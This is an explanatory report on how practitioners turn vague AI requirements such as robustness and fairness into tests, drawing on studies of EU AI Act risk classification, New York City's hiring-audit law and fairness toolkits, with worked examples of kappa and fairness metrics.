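# Can engineers put vague safety requirements into practice? What studies of practitioners show

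## What makes a requirement vague, and how the question has been studied

A requirement states what a system, or the organisation responsible for it, must do or achieve. Laws, company policies, technical standards and project documents for artificial intelligence (AI) contain many requirements like "The system shall be robust", often with "fair", "safe" or "adequate" in place of "robust". Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. Practitioners are the engineers, data scientists, product managers and compliance staff who build, test, document or approve AI systems, and they have to turn such requirements into code, tests and release decisions.

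Suppose the system reads chest X-rays in a hospital. Before anyone can say whether it meets the requirement, somebody has to settle six things:

1. Scope: whether the requirement applies to this system, and to which parts of it (the model alone, or also the software that prepares the images).
2. Meaning: what the system must withstand, which could be blurred images, a new make of scanner or pictures that an attacker has altered.
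3. Measure: what to count, such as the fall in accuracy when the images are blurred.
4. Threshold: how large a fall is acceptable.
5. Evidence: which images to test on, how many, and who runs the test.
6. Verdict: who decides whether the result is good enough, and what happens if it is not.

The sections below take these decisions in that order. Operationalizing a requirement means settling all six in a form that people can carry out. For example, one hospital supplier might operationalize "robust" by requiring that a model's accuracy on 5,000 blurred X-rays stay within two percentage points of its accuracy on the sharp originals. A team that did not build the model would run the test, and the supplier would delay the release if the model failed. Another supplier might test only against deliberate attacks and approve a system that would have failed on the blurred images. When suppliers try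 to meet the same requirement in such different ways, the result is called divergent implementation.

People can interpret the same requirement differently because of their training. An engineer told to assess robustness will look for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer reading Article 15 of the AI Act will think of obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's work. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) offer this contrast as an illustration in *MARLA*, a proposal for how regulators could learn from the Act as companies apply it; they did not observe it in a study. They also note that experts have many metrics for bias, robustness, accuracy and explainability but no consensus on what score counts as compliance.

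### Vague, ambiguous and general

A sentence is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from American rules on electronic health records, which require software to let a user "electronically record, modify, and retrieve" a patient's vital signs. "Electronically" may apply to all three verbs or only to the first.

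A sentence is vague when it has one meaning but no sharp boundary between where it is true and where it is false. "Fred is tall" is vague because, at some heights, fluent English speakers who have measured him can still disagree about whether he is tall. Philosophers call these borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports that most philosophers define vagueness by such cases, so a word is vaguer the more of them it allows.

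Massey and colleagues classify vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, since a vague statement also lacks a single clear interpretation. That is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to know which sentences need a lawyer's help, but the two problems are resolved differently. A writer can resolve an ambiguity by saying which reading she meant, but she can't resolve vagueness that way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker can declare that by "child" he meant a young person rather than somebody's offspring, but he cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. He can only stipulate a line for some purpose, and others can then judge whether it is simple, useful and consistent with the clear cases. Similarly, an engineer who tolerates a two-point fall in accuracy has stipulated a line for "robust" rather than discovered what the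 word meant all along, and a colleague who tolerates five points has not misread it.

More testing can resolve cases that are borderline only relative to a particular method, but not those that remain borderline whatever method is used. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. Similarly, more images will settle whether blurring lowers the X-ray system's accuracy by one point or four, but no number of images will settle whether a system that loses four points is "robust". Adding a middle grade such as "partly robust" does not remove the difficulty, because "borderline" has borderline cases of its own.

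People also use "vague" to mean "general." The two differ, since "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases. A company could likewise require every model it releases to pass one numerical test, and the rule would be very general but exact. Practitioners who complain that guidance is too abstract may mean that it has no sharp boundary, or that it covers so many kinds of system that they cannot tell how it applies to their own. A threshold addresses the first complaint, and a worked example for their product addresses the second. "The system shall be robust" is ambiguous about the threat, vague about the degree of robustness, and general enough to cover both an X-ray reader and a chatbot.

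Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that when software requirements are written in everyday language, customers and developers can disagree about what a requirement means without realizing it.

A requirement is testable if independent, competent assessors given the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. The supplier's sentence about blurred X-rays comes close to meeting this definition, unlike "the system shall be robust." A testable requirement can still be a poor one. If the real danger in the hospital is a new scanner, assessors will all agree on the result of the blurred-image test, but the test won't address that danger.

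### Vagueness on purpose

Vague wording is often deliberate, and legal scholars have a well-developed account of when that choice makes sense. They distinguish rules, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, from standards, whose content a judge or regulator settles when applying them to something a person has already done. For example, a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

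Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for the people who must guess what the law requires and for the adjudicator who must decide. When people can learn a rule's content at little cost, they are also more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided only after they act. The lawmaker bears the cost of a rule once, while everyone who acts under a standard bears the cost of interpreting it. This favours rules when many people face the same question, and standards when cases are rare or all different.

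Change over time, like variety, is a reason to leave requirements vague. Massey and colleagues note that lawyers may ask for "reasonable" encryption without naming an algorithm, since a named algorithm could be outdated in a few years. Buscemi and colleagues similarly decline to prescribe how to test an AI system under the AI Act, because they see a risk in standardising before experts have settled on thresholds.

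*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates the law's precision (how finely it distinguishes between kinds of behaviour) from its timing (when somebody supplies the detail). A rule can be crude, and a court can give a standard very fine detail, case by case. So a company that follows the advice to "make it more precise" has not necessarily followed the advice to "decide it in advance", or vice versa.

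The defence of standards does depend on having an adjudicator. "Reasonable speed" is workable partly because courts have ruled on it so many times. A project document that requires robustness may have nobody to make and build up such rulings, and then the engineer has to interpret the requirement without precedent.

### Measuring how far people diverge

A researcher can check whether a requirement is testable by giving the same cases to several people and counting how often they agree. Raw agreement overstates how consistently they judge the cases, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960.

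Say that two engineers independently sort 100 systems into "high risk" and "not high risk", with this result:

| | Engineer B: high risk | Engineer B: not |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A: high risk | 20 | 15 |
| Engineer A: not | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 70 systems out of 100, so observed agreement, written *p*ₒ, is 0.70. Each engineer used the label "high risk" for 35 systems. Had they handed out labels at those same rates but blindly, both would have said "high risk" for 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of the systems and both would have said "not" for 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25%. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the sum of the two, 54.5%. Then

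κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

The engineers' agreement exceeded chance by 15.5 percentage points out of a possible 45.5, or about a third. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Whether 0.34 counts as bad agreement depends on the scale used, so the number is more informative than the labels. On the most common scale, by the statisticians Landis and Koch, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, uses this scale but acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. On a stricter scale in the review *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, 0.34 is "minimal" agreement.

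Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if one label is rare. Suppose the two engineers both say "high risk" for 2 systems, both say "not" for 90, and split evenly on the remaining 8. They now agree 92% of the time, yet kappa falls to 0.29, because almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) call this the kappa paradox in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, and conclude that kappa values can be compared between studies only in broad terms. The cases that matter most for safety are often the rare ones, so it is worth asking for the raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside any kappa.

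Kappa can also hide the pattern that a vague threshold is most likely to produce, where one person is stricter than another. If engineer A calls all 30 disputed systems in the table high risk and B calls none of them high risk, raw agreement is still 70%, but kappa rises to 0.40.

A low value also doesn't show why raters disagree. Geijer and colleagues point out that two people may give different ratings because they perceive the image differently or because they understand the steps of the rating scale differently. Radiologists who want to compare images have to assume that everyone understands the scale in the same way. Researchers studying a vague requirement can't assume that everyone understands it in the same way, and the difference in understanding is what they should measure. To isolate it, they would have to hold the evidence fixed and vary the wording.

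### What the research consists of

Researchers who study AI practitioners mostly ask them about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of "responsible AI", the industry's umbrella term for fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims. The search covered papers published from 2018 to August 2025 and found none from 2018, two from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 people on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined these methods. In three, researchers watched and questioned people as they worked, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

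The review found more than 100 papers in which researchers reported that guidance was too abstract for practitioners to apply to the systems they were building. Unfamiliarity with guidance could explain this complaint in the early studies, when many practitioners had never used an ethics toolkit or seen a company policy on the subject. Since about 2023, far more practitioners have done both, but interviewees in 2024 and 2025 still described difficulty turning their own company's policy into daily work.

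But more than 120 papers reported that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for the task, and more than 120 reported that their companies gave it low priority. Since there were only 161 papers, at least 80 must have reported both obstacles, and at least 60 of the papers on abstract guidance must also have reported low priority. An engineer with two days for the task, no training in statistics and a vague policy may well blame the policy, and we can't tell from the counts whether clearer wording would have helped her. The counts are also of papers that mention a theme, so "120 of 161" does not mean that three in four practitioners lack expertise.

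Interviews are good for establishing that a problem exists and how it comes about, including details an outsider would not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. Repeated interviews can also track change. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Vaast, who in 2023 went back to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020 and heard that people around them now took AI ethics more seriously. That is decent evidence about perceptions, but not evidence that the systems those people built had changed. Nor does an interview test whether someone who says she would have complied with clearer wording would actually have done so.

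Surveys reach more people, but the respondents are not always the people who do the work. The largest survey that Deng and colleagues describe on this point is Bughin's from 2024, which covered more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. They reported that their organisations struggled to apply published guidelines because the guidelines did not match the stages of development.

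Experiments are scarce partly because of what the reviewers excluded. They left out research on general software engineering and studies with no industry practitioners, so the 161 studies omit most experiments in which students or programmers build to a written requirement, even though these are relevant to wording. The reviewers also caution that their synthesis has the same limits as the studies it draws on. More than half of the studies recruited participants in the United States or the United Kingdom, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

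The most serious gap concerns the newest systems. Most studies up to August 2025 dealt with predictive or traditional machine learning, such as models that score loan applications, and Deng and colleagues think it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. They call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where few of these researchers have worked. The evidence on such companies' frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models, therefore comes mainly from what the companies and their outside assessors have published.

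## Deciding whether the requirement applies

The supplier of the X-ray reader has to meet Article 15's robustness requirement only if the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. If the supplier wrongly decides that the system isn't high-risk, nobody chooses a measure, sets a threshold or runs the blurred-image test, and a regulator who investigates later will find no test result to dispute. A supplier that wrongly decides the system is high-risk wastes money on tests the law didn't require, but those tests still produce evidence.

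Under both the AI Act and New York City's law on hiring software, companies usually decide for themselves whether the requirements apply to them. The answer depends on a long series of conditions under the Act and mostly on one phrase in the New York law.

### The AI Act as a series of questions

The European Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of risk levels. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, argues that the pyramid fails to classify systems comprehensively and redraws the rules as a diagram of yes-or-no questions. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, took a similar approach when they built a web tool that lets practitioners classify their own systems. In condensed form, a user of the tool has to answer these questions:

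1. Reach: Does the company sell the system in the EU, or do people there use its outputs or feel its effects? Does an exemption apply, such as the one for military systems?
2. Definition: Is it an "AI system", meaning a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers its outputs instead of following only fixed rules?
3. Prohibition: Does the provider intend it for a banned practice, such as social scoring?
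4. High risk because of the product: Is it a product, or a "safety component" of one, that an outside body must assess under any of 20 other EU laws?
5. High risk because of the use: Does it serve a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment? If so, does an exception apply, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task? (A system that profiles people cannot use the exceptions.)
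6. Transparency: Does it interact directly with people, generate synthetic content, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits?

The X-ray reader is high-risk as a product, because diagnostic software of this kind generally needs an outside assessment under EU medical device law. Some systems fall into two categories. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk because of its use, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

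Practitioners who have classified a system correctly also need to know when the requirements for that category start to apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) describe these stages in *Studying AI Act Mentions* as background to their research on developers. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, the duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025 and the transparency duties since August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their outputs in a machine-readable way. Lawmakers have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027–2028, so in December 2026 the X-ray supplier could correctly conclude that its system is high-risk and that Article 15 does not yet apply to it.

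A team that settled the question in 2025 would therefore have had to reopen it. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners. They found that organisations often had no structured way to incorporate legal changes into their projects, which is plausible, though the sample is very small.

### Where practitioners get stuck

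Schnitzer and colleagues tested their tool with 78 employees of one industrial company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 of the employees classify a real system from their own work, such as software for detecting fights in live video from trains. The other 67 used the tool alone while it logged their clicks, then filled in a questionnaire.

The participants often struggled to tell whether they had an "AI system". In February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, the Commission published guidelines on the definition, which made clear that systems based on machine learning count. The guidelines resolve many cases, but the new boundary is also vague. They exclude certain systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, without saying how limited that capacity must be.

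"Safety component" caused a different problem because it has more than one legal definition. The Act as adopted in 2024 covers a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The EU's Machinery Regulation limits the term to components that a company places on the market separately. For example, a manufacturer might build a camera module into its own metal press to stop the press when a hand comes near. The module fits the Act's definition, but an engineer who has worked with the Machinery Regulation for years could rule it out because nobody sells it separately. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that someone who uses the wrong definition may misclassify a system without noticing. Even users with the right definition found it hard to apply, and there were no court rulings to help them.

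The question about other EU laws was hard mainly because a practitioner needs to know which of the 20 laws covers the product and when that law calls for an outside assessment. Clearer wording in the AI Act would not remove the need for that knowledge. Users also had difficulty when a system was unfinished or had many purposes, since the answers depend heavily on what the system is for.

Several participants misread the question about prohibited practices and considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of its intended use. Someone classifying the train software, for example, might imagine an operator using it to follow political protesters, and conclude that the Act bans it. Schnitzer and colleagues trace the misreading to Article 5 of the Act, which describes actions and their outcomes more than types of system. The question was ambiguous rather than vague, so clearer wording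 could fix it.

Ten of the 11 observed participants later answered a questionnaire, and half agreed that they had felt confident using the tool as a self-service aid to classify a system. Only a quarter agreed that the wording of the questions had caused them difficulty, but researchers in the session had sometimes explained the wording when asked. Among the 67 participants who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the question about other EU laws.

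The logs also showed that users opened definitions and worked examples most often. Links to the text of the Act proved the least useful form of support. Only six of the 67 opened an expert's contact details, yet questionnaire respondents rated access to an expert highest. Schnitzer and colleagues' explanation is that people who need an expert value one greatly and the rest don't care. They recommend an official catalogue of classified systems that gives the reasoning for each step of the classification.

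These figures measure difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. The researchers saw some people misclassify their systems, but they did not check the 78 classifications against a legal answer key. The 46 people who reported no difficulty were not necessarily right, because an engineer who confidently applied the Machinery Regulation's definition would also report none.

### How often people classify correctly

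*Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy on a small scale, using a draft of the Act. Seven people with a legal background and nine with a technical one each classified four short case descriptions unaided, then four others with a decision tree. Four of the eight cases were "obvious", meaning that the draft itself dealt with them: a spam filter, a system that recognises patients' emotions, a chatbot, and remote biometric identification of political protesters. The other four came from publications that had described them as difficult.

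The researchers scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, where they could treat the draft as the answer key. Participants classified 65.6% of these correctly unaided and 71.9% with the tree. The lawyers did better under both conditions, but even they got more than a quarter wrong without the tree. The overall improvement could easily be chance, because each percentage rests on 32 answers, of which 21 were correct without the tree and 23 with it. Hanif and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the tree improves accuracy. The error rate is more informative, since about a third of the unaided answers were wrong on cases chosen for being easy.

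To measure agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

| | Unaided | With the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Agreement was low throughout, and on the difficult cases it was even lower with the tree. With 16 participants this drop may be noise, but there is a plausible reason for it. Breaking a classification into steps helps only if people can answer each step consistently. According to the longer account of the experiment, *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (2024), the tree's first question is whether the system could "cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values". Two people who disagree about whether the potential harm is "significant" will take different branches from the start and may end up with different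 classifications.

Some of the disagreement may have come from missing facts rather than from the Act. One of the difficult cases read, in full, "AI systems for automatic transcription or enhancement of speech", but the risk class depends on who uses the transcripts and for what. The researchers themselves listed two possible classes for it.

Real systems come with more detail, but their risk class can still be unclear. Hanif and colleagues cite a 2023 study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, in which the risk class of about 40% of 106 corporate AI systems remained unclear. That study also used the draft Act, so the share may differ under the final Act and the Commission's later guidance.

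Guidance can lead to mistakes about scope if people confuse it with the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for mentions of the Act. Of more than four million repository cards, where owners describe what they have uploaded, 1,394 mentioned the Act in a relevant way. On most of these, owners stated that they complied or that users were responsible for complying. On nine, they claimed that all or part of the Act did not apply.

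One of the nine owners wrote that the model was not a "general-purpose AI model" because its training had used less computation than the Act's threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Act sets no such threshold for this category and refers instead to models with "significant generality". The figure comes from Commission guidelines that are not legally binding, and officials chose it as a convenient indication. The owner may still have been right about the category, but mistook the figure for part of the definition. A model outside the category can also bring duties, for instance if a company uses it to screen job applicants.

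### An exact metric behind a vague trigger

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules prescribe an exact metric, the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. But the law covers a tool only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

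The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, tried to define this phrase more precisely. Under its rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. This definition is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "substantially assist", but whether a tool is covered still depends on how people inside a company make decisions. Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring résumés. One interviews whoever scores highest, and so needs an audit. The other shows recruiters the score next to the résumé and tells them to use their judgement, and its lawyers conclude that the law does not apply. If those recruiters rarely read past the score, the lawyers are probably wrong, but nobody outside the company could know this, and the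 recruiters may not realize it either.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups often wanted the city to delete the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, one of whom called the law "too open for interpretation when it comes to the scope of the systems". The researchers conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

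In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had published audit reports or notices to candidates. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including documents that employers sent in afterwards. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

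The search can't establish the compliance rate, because each employer decides whether its own tool is covered and doesn't have to publish the decision. The rate would be 5% if the law covered all 267 employers, 70% if it covered 20 of them, including the 14, and 100% if it covered only the 14. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may have no tool that the law covers, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where the students didn't find it.

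Other evidence partly explains the missing audits. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York in order to comply, which a count of published audits would miss. Some employers had posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, although that is not enough to exempt a tool from the law. Another published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. So at least some of the employers that published no audit were not complying, but nobody knows how many.

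Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad result. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a low one could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the level below which American regulators usually suspect discrimination. Yet auditors had said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, so the published audits probably make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

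A longer search also lacked a count of the companies the law covers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They compared this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. But much of that software may only store applications or schedule interviews, which would not bring it under the law.

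Employers who accepted that the law applied to them still produced audits that are hard to compare. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, so it should never exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

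The data used in the audits varied even more. Three quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants, which is the preferred source under the law, but 16% used test data, and some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Auditors also disagreed about who was independent enough to do the work. Some people Groves and colleagues interviewed saw no conflict in advising a client and auditing it, while others thought an auditor must not give advice. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit.

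The city did little to settle these questions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32. Vague wording is not the only explanation for the gap, since the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

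The department also relied on complaints to find violations, but when auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Even if every call got through, the department would be depending on applicants, who cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score. DLA Piper reports that the department has agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could let someone outside the employer check whether a tool "substantially assists" its decisions.

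## Choosing what to measure: studies of fairness toolkits

New York's hiring law specifies the number an auditor must calculate, but most fairness requirements don't specify a measure. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes one for a loan approval system, which must ensure that applicants are "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider an applicant's income, so the developer must first guess what "regardless" rules out. The developer must then decide what to count as unfair treatment, and the same system can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another.

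### One hiring model, several verdicts

Suppose that a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants from two groups, and that it knows which applicants are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Selected | 50 | 20 |
| Selected and qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Selected but not qualified | 10 | 4 |

The model selects 50% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B. These shares are called selection rates, and demographic parity requires them to be equal. The impact ratio is 0.4 (20% divided by 50%), which is below the American regulators' threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, so the model fails.

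The true positive rate is the share of *qualified* applicants that the model selects. It is 80% in both groups (40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B), so the model satisfies equal opportunity, which compares only these rates. Precision is the share of *selected* applicants who are qualified. It is also 80% in both groups, so shortlisted applicants from either group are equally likely to be qualified.

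The false positive rate is the share of *unqualified* applicants that the model selects. It is 20% in group A (10 of 50) and 5% in group B (4 of 80). Equalized odds requires both the true and false positive rates to match across groups, so the model does not meet this criterion.

The conflict comes from the base rates, meaning the share of each group that is qualified (50% and 20%). Write *p* for a group's base rate, *t* for its true positive rate, *v* for its precision and *s* for its selection rate. Qualified people whom the model selects make up *p* × *t* of the group, and they also make up *s* × *v* of it, so

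*s* = *p* × *t* / *v*

If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, the selection rates must differ in the same proportion as the base rates. Here that proportion is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which is the impact ratio. The false positive rate, *f*, is the selected but unqualified share of the group divided by the whole unqualified share:

*f* = *s* × (1 − *v*) / (1 − *p*)

A higher base rate makes the top of this fraction larger and the bottom smaller, so Group A must have the higher false positive rate unless precision is 100%. Even a perfect model, which selected all 70 qualified applicants and nobody else, would have an impact ratio of 0.4.

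The company can fix any one of these failures, but doing so would create another. To pass the four-fifths rule without changing group A's shortlist, it would have to select 40 people from group B. Only 20 of them could be qualified, so precision for group B would fall to 50% or lower. To satisfy equalized odds, it could select 12 more unqualified people from group B, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 20%. Its precision would fall to 50%, and the impact ratio would reach only 0.64.

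Boufaied and colleagues point to the same conflict in COMPAS, American software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Making its precision equal for Black and white defendants rules out equal error rates. Which matters more depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the hiring example, a false positive means an unqualified person gets an interview, while in court it means a person is wrongly labelled dangerous.

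The choice also depends on whether the company trusts its own records. It can calculate selection rates without knowing who is qualified, but the other measures need a label for who is qualified, which usually comes from somebody's past judgement. If managers have underrated people from group B for years, the base rate of 20% is partly a product of discrimination. A company that suspects this has a reason to prefer the impact ratio, while one that trusts its labels has a reason to prefer the true positive rate, and more statistics won't settle which company is right.

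### What practitioners take "fair" to mean

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 software practitioners whose work spanned 23 countries. They recruited people for their experience with AI and did not mention fairness, so as not to attract only those who already cared about it. Twelve participants defined fairness by the quality and balance of the data and the results that follow from it. Ten described how the model treats different groups, and four described ethical conduct during development. (A few gave answers of more than one kind.)

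These definitions lead to different work. Someone who thinks fairness means balanced data will collect more records and may never calculate any of the measures above. One participant said that a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The hiring model meets that standard because 86% of its decisions are correct. It is also more accurate for group B (92%) than for group A (80%), because few people in group B are qualified and rejecting an applicant from that group is usually correct.

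The vocabulary can confuse specialists too. In their introduction, Boufaied and colleagues treat "demographic parity" and "statistical parity" as two names for one definition, but a few pages later they describe the two as conflicting measures.

Teams also have to decide which groups to compare. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, studied how 33 practitioners at three technology companies planned evaluations that report a model's performance separately for each demographic group. The practitioners had trouble choosing metrics, identifying the groups that mattered and finding data about them. A company that compares men with women and old with young may miss a problem that affects only older women. It also can't compare groups that its data don't record. In Sweden, for example, datasets seldom include race.

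### Using a toolkit for the first time

Fairness toolkits are software packages that calculate such measures and offer methods for reducing the gaps. In 2021 Lee and Singh compared six of them and rated Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) among the most useful and best documented. AIF360 had more than 70 metrics by 2022.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched eleven practitioners try both toolkits. The participants had met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each received data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools, including their grades, sex and parents' jobs, and had to build a model that predicted future performance to help teachers decide who needed tutoring. In an hour-long session afterwards, they explored the toolkits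 for about half an hour, then picked one and wrote code to assess and reduce unfairness, thinking aloud as they worked. They had to decide for themselves which groups and measures mattered.

Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness", and it often fails because other attributes can act as proxies for the missing one. A hiring model that never receives an applicant's sex can still use career breaks or membership of a women's football club. None of the seven considered whether the remaining attributes might be proxies. Removing the attribute can also widen the gap between groups, and if a team drops it from the test data too, nobody can calculate the gap.

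Participants also changed the problem to suit the software. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade. Five of them switched to models that sort cases into classes when they discovered that both toolkits supported these better. Only two participants objected to letting a toolkit's limits determine the kind of model. The switch matters because sorting pupils into "needs tutoring" and "does not" requires a cut-off. Whoever sets the cut-off also sets the base rates, and so affects which fairness tests the model can pass.

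Most participants then copied code from the toolkits' tutorials. Only one tried to work out what a particular metric or sensitive attribute would mean for these pupils. People are more likely to copy when they have an hour with unfamiliar software, but participants said time pressure would lead them to do the same at work. In a separate survey, 14 of the 24 practitioners who answered the question agreed that they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

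Several participants wanted to talk to education or legal experts, and 21 of 27 survey respondents said they would involve legal or regulatory experts in a fairness issue. But in interviews for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), most interviewees described no serious effort to reach such people.

### Running every metric and keeping some

Balayn and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to investigate whether a hospital could use a model to predict which patients would return within 30 days. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness metrics, so after this first task the researchers taught them one of the toolkits and gave them a similar task about the use of medical services.

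Before the tutorial, the ten participants did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed whether their models might treat groups unequally and how the metrics traded off against each other. The toolkits may not account for all of this useful change, since some participants said the interviewer's questions had made them more aware of these issues than the software had.

But 12 of the 30 ran all the available fairness metrics without considering what each one meant, and declared the model satisfactory once some of the values looked good enough, often on metrics they had picked arbitrarily. Applied to the hiring model, this method could produce a report that cites equal true positive rates and equal precision but leaves out the impact ratio of 0.4. Every number would be correct, and the writer might sincerely believe that the model was fair. A toolkit with 70 metrics makes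 such a report easier to produce, since a model that fails many of them will probably pass a few.

The habit was less common among people with more experience of fairness work:

| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| Extensive | 2 of 11 |

The groups are small, and people who stay in this work for years are probably more interested in it to begin with. How participants had learned also seemed to matter. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. The ten who had discussed the subject with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines all judged metrics by the use case. Three participants with long experience in machine learning compared the model's results across groups though they had never heard of equalized odds, so knowing the terms isn't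 strictly necessary. Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between users of the two toolkits.

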